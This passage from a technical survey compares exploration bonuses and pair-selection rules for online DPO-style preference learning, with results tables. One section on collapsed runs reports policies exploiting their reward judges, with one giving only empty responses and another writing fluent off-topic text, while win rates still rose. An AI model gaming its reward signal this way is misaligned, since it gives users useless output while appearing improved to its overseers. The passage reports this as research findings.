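1. The exact solution for the best policy gives the maximum in closed form, $B(r)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$.
2. Training the policy directly, as DPO does, replaces $r(x,y)$ with $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, so the bonus becomes $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\big]$.
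3. The average in that expression is the sum of $\pi(y\mid x)$ over all responses, which is 1, and $\log 1=0$.

The bonus is zero for every policy, so only the ordinary DPO loss remains. This happens because adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt raises the best attainable reward without changing the fit to the labels or the resulting policy. A reward model can therefore get a bonus of any size without encouraging exploration.

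The objection does not apply to the losses that researchers actually train with. SELM's relative scores and VPO's calibration distribution both prevent a constant from raising the bonus, so the bonus does not cancel. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and show that the XPO and SELM losses meet their own condition for optimism, which requires the bonus to push a response's probability up more strongly the less often past policies have sampled it. They criticize XPO because its derivation depends on the KL penalty and doesn't extend to other measures of distance from the reference model.

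The unmodified bonus is harmful with some of those other measures. Under forward KL, which swaps the two distributions in the KL formula, the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the reference model's responses. That average is highest when the policy equals the reference model, whereas XPO's bonus pushes it down.

Li and colleagues propose a family of replacements, the general exploratory bonus (GEB). Under the usual KL penalty, the three versions they test reward high values of $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ or $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$, averaged over the reference model's responses. Like XPO's bonus, all three increase as those responses become less likely, but they differ in how the strength of the incentive depends on the current probability. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to losing responses, so that it never lowers the probability of a winning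 one.

### Testing the earlier bonuses side by side

To check the derivation, Li and colleagues included a baseline they call the "failed exploratory bonus", which is the theoretical formula without any of the practical modifications. They trained Llama-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 for three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. The table gives win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts, under the usual KL penalty. The ± values are standard deviations over five repeated runs.

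| Bonus | Mistral, main run | Mistral, five runs | Llama, main run | Llama, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 78.4 | 77.5 ± 1.3 | 73.1 | 72.9 ± 0.9 |
| Failed bonus | 78.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| SELM | 77.6 | – | 74.2 | – |
| XPO | 79.7 | – | 72.4 | – |
| VPO | 78.6 | – | 71.6 | – |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 81.0 | 80.6 ± 1.0 | 74.3 | 73.9 ± 1.1 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 80.0 | 79.7 ± 1.1 | 74.8 | 74.4 ± 0.9 |
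| GEB, arctanh | 79.7 | 79.6 ± 1.0 | 75.0 | 74.6 ± 1.0 |

The failed bonus gave the same results as DPO, as the derivation implies it must. With forward KL or the Hellinger distance as the penalty, the bonus did 1 to 4 points worse than no bonus in three of four cases.

SELM, XPO and VPO each beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. Their differences from DPO range from −1.5 to +1.3 points, about the variation between repeated runs. The GEB versions beat DPO on both models, with average gains over five runs of 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama. Five of these six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues tried several bonus strengths and reported the best result. This gives GEB a small advantage over DPO, which has no bonus strength to tune.

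There is some direct evidence that the bonus changed what the policy wrote. In the last round, responses from GEB-trained policies tended to have lower probability under the reference model than those from DPO. But their wording was hardly more varied. With DPO, 27.0% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 26.9% to 27.4% with GEB.

The largest gains came from an experiment on problems where good responses were rare. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000. They then trained on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. A test problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

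| Test | DPO | GEB, range of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

This fits the theoretical case for bonuses, which is strongest when the reference model rarely writes the best response. It also agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh responses help most in that situation. But variety raises scores on a test that allows 16 attempts, so the gain in single answers may be smaller. After the ordinary chat training, the three versions scored 0.8 to 3.4 points above DPO on MATH-500.

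### Bonuses that depend on past comparisons

SE-POPO, a 2025 method by Chen, Chen and colleagues, replaces the optimistic reward with an optimistic probability of winning, to avoid guarantees that worsen exponentially as the range of rewards grows. In the form given by Li and colleagues, it rewards high values of $\sigma(-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ on the reference model's responses. This function levels off, so the pressure to make a response less likely fades once it is already much less likely than under the reference model. With the logarithm in XPO, that pressure stays constant.

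Unlike these bonuses, count-based bonuses directly account for how many similar comparisons the oracle has already labelled. In a textbook bandit, the bonus for an arm shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ plays. COPO, another 2025 method, applies a count-based bonus to preference learning. Simple counts help little with language models because a long response almost never appears twice, so a method has to estimate how often similar responses have appeared.

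Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure similarity using the internal activations of the starting model. Their method, DEPO, turns each response into a vector of 512 numbers and represents a pair by the difference $\psi$ between its two vectors. The uncertainty about a pair is then

$$b=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{s}\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

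where the sum runs over past comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The program recalculates the factor $\gamma$ as comparisons accumulate, so that the typical size of $b$ stays about the same from round to round. If comparisons were of completely unrelated kinds, each with its own coordinate, the square root would equal $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$ after $n$ comparisons of the same kind. With $\lambda=1$, it would fall from 1 to 0.71 after one label and to 0.30 after ten. With real activations, a label also reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs.

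In practice DEPO maximizes the usual DPO objective plus

$$\alpha\sum_s\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'_s\mid x_s)}+b_s\right)$$

where $y'_s$ is one of the two responses in each past pair. Unlike XPO's bonus, this term raises the probability of a response that the program has already sampled. Its purpose is to stop the policy from abandoning a kind of response after only a few unfavourable labels.

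Suppose training has lowered a response's probability until the first term inside the sigmoid is −2. The upward push is proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.105 if $b=0$ and 0.197 if $b=1$, so the push is nearly twice as strong when there is little evidence against the response. For a response whose probability hasn't changed, however, greater uncertainty slightly weakens the push. With the default settings, a typical $b$ is at most about 0.02, so both effects are much smaller.

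### DEPO's results and the strength of its bonus

Zhang, Tang and colleagues started from the same Llama 3 model as Xie and colleagues, also trained it for three rounds, and used a different 8-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. The last two columns show how often the oracle preferred the trained policy to the starting model.

| Bonus | AlpacaEval 2 | Held-out training prompts | AlpacaEval prompts, judged by the oracle |
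|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 91.6 ± 0.4 |
| SE-POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 92.4 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |

DEPO leads DPO by 5.4 points on AlpacaEval but by only 1.6 in each of the oracle's comparisons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues do not explain what the ± figures measure or how many runs they cover, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are. All four methods scored within 0.2 points of one another on general knowledge.

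Another experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, with test cases deciding which of two programs was better. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for DPO. XPO and SE-POPO improved on DPO by less than one percentage point at each level.

DEPO collected somewhat more varied pairs than DPO. In the space of response vectors, the ten directions with the most variation accounted for 59% of the total variation, compared with 69% for DPO.

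The results depended strongly on $\alpha$. Cutting $\alpha$ to a tenth of its default value lowered the win rate on held-out prompts from 74.1% to 72.2%, and doubling it lowered the win rate to 72.4%, both about the same as DPO's 72.5%. On the AlpacaEval prompts, doubling $\alpha$ gave 89.6%, worse than having no bonus. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that GEB worked about equally well with a bonus anywhere from a millionth to a hundredth of the size of the main loss.

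With the weakest bonus, DEPO's average reward on held-out prompts was −3.89, against −2.36 for DPO. The two should be about equal, because DEPO turns into DPO as $\alpha$ approaches zero. A gap this large suggests that something other than the bonus differed between the runs, or that results vary more from run to run than the ± figures indicate.

Another test found that DEPO worked better when both responses in a pair came from the current policy. It won 92.5% of the oracle's comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 91.7% when one response came from the previous round's policy and the other from the reference model. The average reward was also much higher. XPO's theory instead favours taking one response from the reference model, because taking both from the current policy can prevent exploration when $\beta$ is small. Zhang, Tang and colleagues suggest that two responses from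 the current policy are closer in quality, so comparing them is more informative.

### The gain over the same training without a bonus

Across these experiments, adding a bonus to three rounds of DPO with the usual KL penalty changed the final score on chat tests by between −1.5 and +5.4 points, with most changes below 3 points. The mathematics experiment with rare correct answers showed larger gains, of 3 to 8 points.

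Other choices in the training setup can matter more than the bonus. DPO without a bonus scored 27.3 on AlpacaEval in Xie and colleagues' experiment and 36.1 in Zhang, Tang and colleagues' experiment, although both started from the same model and ran the same number of rounds. The two experiments used different oracles, and they may also have differed in how they sampled and scored responses.

These papers do not report label-efficiency ratios, but the scores after each round give rough limits. On both chat benchmarks, XPO was below DPO's final, third-round score after two rounds and above it after three. The same is true of DEPO on the prompts judged by its oracle. If the rounds are equal in size, both methods needed between two and three rounds of labels to match DPO's final score, so the bonus gave a label-efficiency ratio between 1 and 1.5 at that score.

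## Simple selection rules against random pairs in online DPO

With DPO, a program can choose pairs without an ensemble, because the policy already gives every response an implicit score, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Some simple rules pick pairs by this score. Others only change how the program samples the responses, for example by drawing each response in a pair from a different policy.

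### Active Preference Learning

In February 2024, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule with two parts, known as APL. The first part picks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, estimated from $N=8$ samples:

$$H(x)\approx-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi(y_n\mid x)$$

Entropy is high when the policy could respond to the prompt in many ways. The second part selects pairs with a wide margin between the two responses' implicit scores, $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$.

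On a summarization task, the program drew 8,192 prompts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy and had the policy write two responses to each. It then sent the 128 pairs with the widest margins to the oracle. After each batch, it reset the policy to its starting parameters and retrained it on all the pairs labelled so far.

Muldrew and colleagues select pairs with wide margins, whereas uncertainty sampling labels the pairs whose estimated difference is closest to zero. They base this choice on the DPO gradient, which weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$. With a margin of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the oracle contradicts the policy and 0.12 if it agrees. With a margin of zero, the weight is 0.5 either way. The rule is therefore meant to find pairs that the policy orders confidently but wrongly.

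This argument works only if such mistakes are common. Suppose the policy gives its favourite in a pair a probability $p$ of winning, and is wrong about a fraction $e$ of such pairs. The average weight then differs from 0.5 by

$$ep+(1-e)(1-p)-\tfrac12=\tfrac12(2e-1)(2p-1)$$

which is positive only if the policy is wrong more than half the time. But wide margins have another advantage. Near-duplicate responses get nearly equal scores, so the rule avoids them, and a label on such a pair would hardly change the policy anyway.

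### The first reported gains

Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks, using GPT-4 both to label the pairs and to judge the results. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model completed IMDB film reviews, where positive reviews were preferred, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts. The table gives win rates averaged over nine random seeds, measured against the starting model for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit posts. Standard errors are between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

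| Task and labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

After training on the first batch, the rules perform about the same. The margin rule can't have an advantage yet, because the policy still equals the reference model when the rule chooses that batch, so every implicit score is zero. In later batches, the margin rule led random selection by 1 to 6 points. Entropy alone helped little, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend using only the margin, which also takes less compute.

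On reviews, the combined rule reached 89% with 512 labels, while random selection needed 768 to reach 88%, so the combined rule was at least 1.5 times as label-efficient. On summaries, the margin rule matched random selection's final 56% with half the labels, but the learning curves there are so flat that noise could account for much of the saving.

Muldrew and colleagues also found that the margin rule had, as intended, chosen many pairs that the policy ordered confidently but wrongly, whereas random selection had chosen few.

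### A larger comparison with random pairs

In April 2026, Oh and colleagues tested APL in online DPO with newer models and many more labels. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, split into harmlessness and helpfulness, and from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Each setting used 10,000 examples.

The judges ranged widely in quality. DeBERTa, a small, older reward model, was a weak judge. Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, was a strong one, and Beaver, with 7 billion parameters, specialized in safety. Three sizes of GPT-5 supplied higher-quality labels. In each setting, the same judge labelled the pairs and measured the win rate over the starting model.

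Both arms had the same starting policy, prompt pool, number of labels and number of updates. The APL arm first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, then chose the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The random arm sampled pairs uniformly from the candidates. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds, with random selection first and APL second.

| Prompts and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
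|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 † |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 † | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 † |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96.1 / 91.5 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 92.9 / 81.6 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 92.5 / 72.0 | 62.3 / 64.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 |
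| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 / 43.9 † | 74.3 / 63.1 | 77.3 / 62.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 45.9 / 53.4 † | 42.6 / 61.5 † | 53.0 / 56.0 † |

The daggers mark settings in which at least one run seems to have collapsed, meaning the policy lost much of its general ability. Qwen2.5-7B was trained only on UltraFeedback with GPT-5 judges. Under the full GPT-5, its win rate was 54.7 with random pairs and 49.0 with APL. The corresponding rates were 58.1 and 51.6 under GPT-5 mini, and 53.4 and 49.1 under GPT-5 nano.

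Oh and colleagues conclude that APL has little or no advantage over random selection, but their results are even less favourable to APL. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons. In the 20 comparisons with no sign of a collapse, it led in 16, by as much as 20 points, while APL never led by more than 2.

Random selection also won all six comparisons judged by GPT-5 models. With Qwen2.5-7B, these judges preferred the APL policies to the starting model only about half the time, so by this measure the policies had barely improved. Some of the differences are within the noise of three seeds, but the overall pattern makes a general gain from APL unlikely.

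### Why the rule may have stopped helping

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model needs only light steering after pretraining, and that random samples from its current policy already provide varied and relevant comparisons. If so, a rule for selecting pairs would add little. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it because they didn't vary the strength of pretraining separately.

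The studies also used different numbers of labels. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768, and on reviews the margin rule's lead over random selection had already shrunk from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 at 768. The 2026 study's settings suggest about 10,000 labels per run. If APL saves labels only at the very start, comparing finished policies would not show the saving.

The implicit scores may also be a poor guide to which pairs are useful. Tang and colleagues found that a policy can write good responses and still rank the responses in existing pairs no better than chance, so a wide margin between implicit scores doesn't guarantee a difference in quality.

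The entropy step could also do some harm by narrowing the range of prompts. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so it tends to favor prompts that call for long responses. Neither study includes a term like BAL-PM's to keep the prompts varied.

Neither the entropy nor the margin in APL measures epistemic uncertainty, although Oh and colleagues call the method uncertainty-based. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would be acceptable, however well the policy has learned the oracle's preferences. The margin comes from a single set of parameters, so it can't show whether other parameters that fit the labels equally well would rank the pair differently. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against rules that use an ensemble, such as the one for which Asghari and colleagues report much larger savings.

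Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, no policy above 7 billion parameters, and prompts from only two sources, which don't cover code or long reasoning. They name diversity-based rules as an important alternative. Liu and colleagues had earlier rerun APL at several model sizes as a baseline for Thompson sampling.

### Runs that collapsed

Besides win rates, Oh and colleagues measured how training changed each policy's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. APL showed its clearest advantage on this measure, when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness.

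| Judge | Benchmark change, random pairs | Benchmark change, APL |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Skywork | +0.30 ± 0.56 | +0.23 ± 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.33 ± 0.10 | +0.79 ± 0.05 |

The ± values are standard deviations over three seeds. With the Beaver judge, random selection had a mean of −9.55 and a standard deviation of 15.90, which would fit one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing less than half a point each. If all three runs had lost about 10 points, the standard deviation would have been small. The average loss therefore seems to come mostly from one run that failed completely.

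Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may make training more stable in fragile settings, even if it doesn't save labels. Their UltraFeedback results weaken this idea. With the Skywork judge, the benchmark scores of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B fell by more than 9 points on average under both APL and random selection, with standard deviations of about 15 to 17. With DeBERTa and Llama-3.2-3B, the average score fell only under APL, changing by −9.42 ± 18.90 compared with +1.11 ± 0.57 for random pairs.

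Of the 27 settings, six show signs of a collapse with random pairs and three with APL. If each of these settings contains one failed run, about 6 of 81 runs failed with random pairs and 3 of 81 with APL. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. More seeds in the settings prone to collapse would show whether APL prevents failures.

### A rising win rate with falling ability

A collapsed policy can still have a high win rate. Oh and colleagues tracked the responses to 16 prompts during one Gemma-2B training run with the Beaver judge.

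| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | – |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | – |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

By the end, the policy gave only empty responses, and the judge preferred them to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. Beaver specializes in safety, and an empty response can't contain anything harmful. With DeBERTa as the judge, a Llama-3.2-3B policy learned to write fluent text unrelated to the prompt, such as a remark about an election in reply to a question about naphthalene.

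Smaller losses are harder to notice from win rate alone. With Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa and the harmlessness prompts, benchmark accuracy fell by 5.33 points under random selection and 2.07 points under APL. The standard deviation for random selection was only 1.50 points, so all three runs must have lost accuracy. Random selection still had a slightly higher win rate than APL, 97.9% compared with 96.7%.

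However, the win rate doesn't always rise when a run collapses. With Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa, the random arm's win rate on harmlessness was 73.7 ± 38.7, which is consistent with two runs near 96% and one near 29%. One failed run can therefore make a selection rule look much better or worse when results are averaged over a few seeds. In all six settings where APL led by more than 2 points, at least one random run appears to have collapsed.

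Collapses were most common with DeBERTa and Skywork, and none of the settings with GPT-5 judges showed signs of one. But a strong reward model did not prevent collapses on UltraFeedback. If an experiment reports only the win rate under the judge that supplied the labels, readers can't tell whether the policy improved or learned to exploit the judge.

### The cost of choosing pairs

APL also took 20.2 times as long per cycle as random selection. Generating candidates, selecting pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 8.95 seconds for random selection. Most of the additional work goes into generating extra candidates and computing their entropies and margins.

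Whether this overhead is acceptable depends on how expensive labels are. If a cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size in the experiment, APL adds less than 3 seconds of processor time per label. An annotator usually needs longer than that just to read two responses, so the overhead would be worthwhile if APL saved a useful number of human labels. With a fast reward model as the oracle, it would be hard to justify even if APL did save labels. In this experiment, APL produced no consistent gain.

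### Pairs from two policies

A program can also make comparisons more varied by drawing the two responses from different policies. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a theoretical case for this. One policy, the main agent, is always the best guess at the optimal policy given the labels so far. The other, the enhancer, only has to produce useful comparisons, so its responses can be worse.

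The paper analyses two choices of enhancer. If existing data cover good responses well, the reference model is enough. Otherwise, the enhancer should be the policy whose responses differ from the main agent's in the directions where past comparisons give the least information. It must also stay close to the main agent, within a KL divergence limit set by the uncertainty it would explore. If the reward is a linear function of $d$ features, this second method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, even without good existing data.

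Nobody can compute that enhancer exactly for a neural network, so the paper lists substitutes from practice that are easier to compute: an earlier or later checkpoint of the same model, the same model at another sampling temperature, or the best of several samples. These follow the theory only loosely, because they make the two responses different without checking what is already known from past labels.

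Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar idea by analyzing how fast DPO's gradient steps converge. The sigmoid in the loss is steepest when two responses have equal scores and flattens as the gap between them grows. Its slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.105 at a gap of 2, so training corrects errors on widely separated pairs more slowly. Their sampler compensates by drawing such pairs more often.

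For a policy that stores one number per response, they prove that after $T$ steps the error is at most $0.588^T$ with pairs drawn uniformly at random and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with their sampler. After five steps, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. But the proof assumes exact gradients, as though the oracle had already judged every pair as often as necessary, so the bounds show how many updates each method needs but not how many labels.

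In the practical version, some pairs are two ordinary samples from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response is drawn from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which exaggerates what training has changed. The other is drawn from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$, which goes halfway back to the reference model. For example, if there are two possible next tokens and training has raised the probability of the first from 20% to 40%, that token has a probability of 52% under the exaggerated distribution and 29% under the halfway one.

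Shi and colleagues compared this sampler with plain sampling over three rounds of DPO. A reward model provided both the labels and the final win rates against the reference model. The win rates shown here are for held-out prompts, and the ± values come from three seeds.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 79.0 ± 0.9 |
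| Both from the current policy | 78.3 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 ± 0.8 | 84.4 ± 1.7 |

The mixed sampler's headline gains over pairs from the reference model are 7.4 points on one set of prompts and 5.4 on the other. Drawing random pairs from the current policy accounts for 5.0 and 4.5 of those points. The mixed sampler adds 2.4 and 0.9 points over random pairs, and the smaller gain is within the noise.

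Simply pairing a response from the current policy with one from the reference model made little difference on the first set and gave slightly worse results on the second. On the second set, this pairing was ahead after two rounds, with 80.3% against 77.5%, so the contrast between the two models may help most early on. DEPO also did better when both responses came from the current policy.

Shi and colleagues caution that reward model scores alone don't establish that a policy is better, and they didn't run public benchmarks. Their labels also carried more information than a binary label would, because the loss used the reward model's estimated probability that each response would win.

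### Varied temperature

Sampling temperature is the easiest setting to change. If two next tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the model samples the less likely one 4% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 16% of the time at 1.3. Over a long response, these differences add up and noticeably change the text.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report describes sampling temperature as important for exploration. Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and kept the best. For the chat model after RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 answers per prompt. This optimum shifted during training, so a fixed temperature may become unsuitable after a few rounds.

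That result concerns the best answer among many samples. It doesn't show that a policy trained on samples drawn at a higher temperature needs fewer labels. A high temperature also makes the samples less typical of the current policy, which could reduce the benefit of on-policy data.

### Best against worst of several samples

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) varied the sampling temperature and also used a reward model to separate the two responses more strongly. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The reward model ranked the eight responses, and DPO trained on the best and the worst.

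The theory of the enhancer motivates this choice, since the best-of-eight and worst-of-eight policies differ strongly from each other but stay close to the current policy. The KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ policy and the original is at most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, about 1.2 for $n=8$. Like the best-and-worst pairs of Lanchantin and colleagues, these pairs do not reduce the number of reward-model labels needed. They reduce the number of human labels only because the reward model replaces human labelers.

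Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the recipe did much better than offline DPO on chat benchmarks.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Iterative DPO, best against worst | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |

The gain over offline DPO includes the effects of fresh responses, mixed temperatures and best-against-worst pairing. Dong and colleagues' ablations vary the reward model and a length penalty, so they don't separate these effects. Shi and colleagues show that best-against-worst pairing roughly matches a sampler that converges quickly in their theory, but they don't test the pairing either.

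Two results from earlier sections come closer to an ablation. In the 30-model pool of Melikidze and colleagues, best-against-worst pairs clearly beat random ones. Xie and colleagues used for comparison a public model trained on the best and worst of eight responses, which beat ordinary iterative DPO on AlpacaEval but lost to it on Arena-Hard. The advantage of this pairing is therefore uncertain when the candidates come from a single policy, and the method requires four times as many responses.

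Pairing the best and worst responses can also magnify a reward model's biases. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of eight responses are on average 2.85 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.13 for two random responses. The winner and loser will therefore differ about 2.5 times as much in any trait that the reward model favours. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation between length and score of 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM, an older one. If the relationship is linear, the best response would be about 0.17 standard deviations longer than the worst with their model and 0.54 with UltraRM.

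The results from the trained policies are consistent with this. With UltraRM, responses to the Arena-Hard prompts averaged 745 in length, compared with 656 with the main reward model, and the AlpacaEval score was 20.7, compared with 31.3. Subtracting a length penalty from the main reward model's scores cut the average length to 382. It raised the AlpacaEval score, which corrects for length, to 38.1, but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 29.1 to 22.1.

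Dong and colleagues could raise the chat scores further, to 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, but only with a significant drop on academic benchmarks. They chose which model to release partly by having people compare responses to randomly chosen prompts.

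## Thompson sampling while the language model learns

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model frozen, and the first tests of APL and XPO used only a few rounds of training. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues combined an ensemble of reward models with a language model that learns after every batch of labels. They presented the method, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They also ran APL, XPO and passive online training in the same software, with the same prompts and oracle, so the results are easier to compare than those from separate papers.

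### One training step

In its ideal form, Thompson sampling would draw a plausible reward model and search all possible responses for the one it scores highest. Nobody can do either exactly with a language model. SEA approximates the range of plausible reward models with 20 small networks on top of a frozen 0.4-billion-parameter model, and it searches only among responses that the current policy has written. A training step goes as follows:

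1. The policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the program draws one ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest.
3. The program picks a second response from the same 20. If users will read the responses, it uses another random ensemble member, as in double Thompson sampling. If paid annotators will label them, it picks the response whose chance against the first varies most across the ensemble.
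4. The oracle labels the pair, and the program stores the label.
5. The ensemble trains on five random batches of stored labels, and the policy trains on the new pairs with DPO or a similar loss.

Because the policy learns, the candidates can improve, unlike those in the frozen-model experiment. If training raises the frequency of a certain kind of excellent answer from one in 10,000 samples to one in 100, the chance that at least one appears among 20 candidates rises from 0.2% to 18%.

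SEA also trains the policy on labels from the ensemble. After the first 1,000 pairs, the oracle labels about 70% of pairs, and a randomly drawn ensemble member labels the rest. SEA never trains the ensemble on these synthetic labels, so the ensemble's mistakes don't enter its own training data.

Liu and colleagues worry that a policy trained only on oracle labels would average out the ensemble's disagreements and stop writing responses that only some members score highly, leaving Thompson sampling with less to choose from. With synthetic labels, if 12 members score one response higher and 8 score the other higher, the first wins 60% of the time, so both rankings influence the policy. Liu and colleagues compare this to Dyna, a 1990 reinforcement learning design in which a learner also trains on experience generated by its own model of the world.

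### Results on Reddit summaries

The task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Liu and colleagues started from Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on summaries. The Skywork reward model served as the oracle, providing up to 50,000 labels, and was also used to calculate the final win rates. With 128 labels per batch, passive online training makes about 390 updates, each on newly generated responses. Each experiment used three random seeds.

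SEA did better than passive online training at all three model sizes and with all three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. Passive online training did better than offline training. Liu and colleagues report that, with DPO, SEA was 2 to 5 times as label-efficient as passive online training, depending on the target win rate.

At 1 billion parameters, offline training reached a win rate of about 70% over the starting model with DPO, IPO or SLiC as the loss. SEA improved on this much more with DPO than with the other two, so the twofold to fivefold saving may not apply to other losses.

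APL needed far fewer labels than passive training at 1 billion parameters, but its advantage shrank with model size and had almost disappeared at 6.9 billion. This agrees with the later finding of Oh and colleagues that APL gave newer models no consistent benefit. They suggested that stronger pretrained models benefit less from a selection rule, and the Pythia results give this some support because they compare models of different sizes within one family. However, SEA still had an advantage at 6.9 billion parameters, so it was still possible to improve on random pairs.

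XPO ended slightly above passive training at 1 billion parameters but below it at the two larger sizes. Fully online training matches XPO's theory much better than the earlier three-round tests did, yet XPO still showed no clear gain. But Liu and colleagues used the XPO paper's recommended settings, which Xie and colleagues had tested in large rounds on a different model. DEPO later proved very sensitive to the strength of its bonus, so XPO might also have needed retuning. SEA had a small advantage in tuning, since Liu and colleagues did a coarse search for its ensemble penalty.

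### Pair choice and synthetic labels

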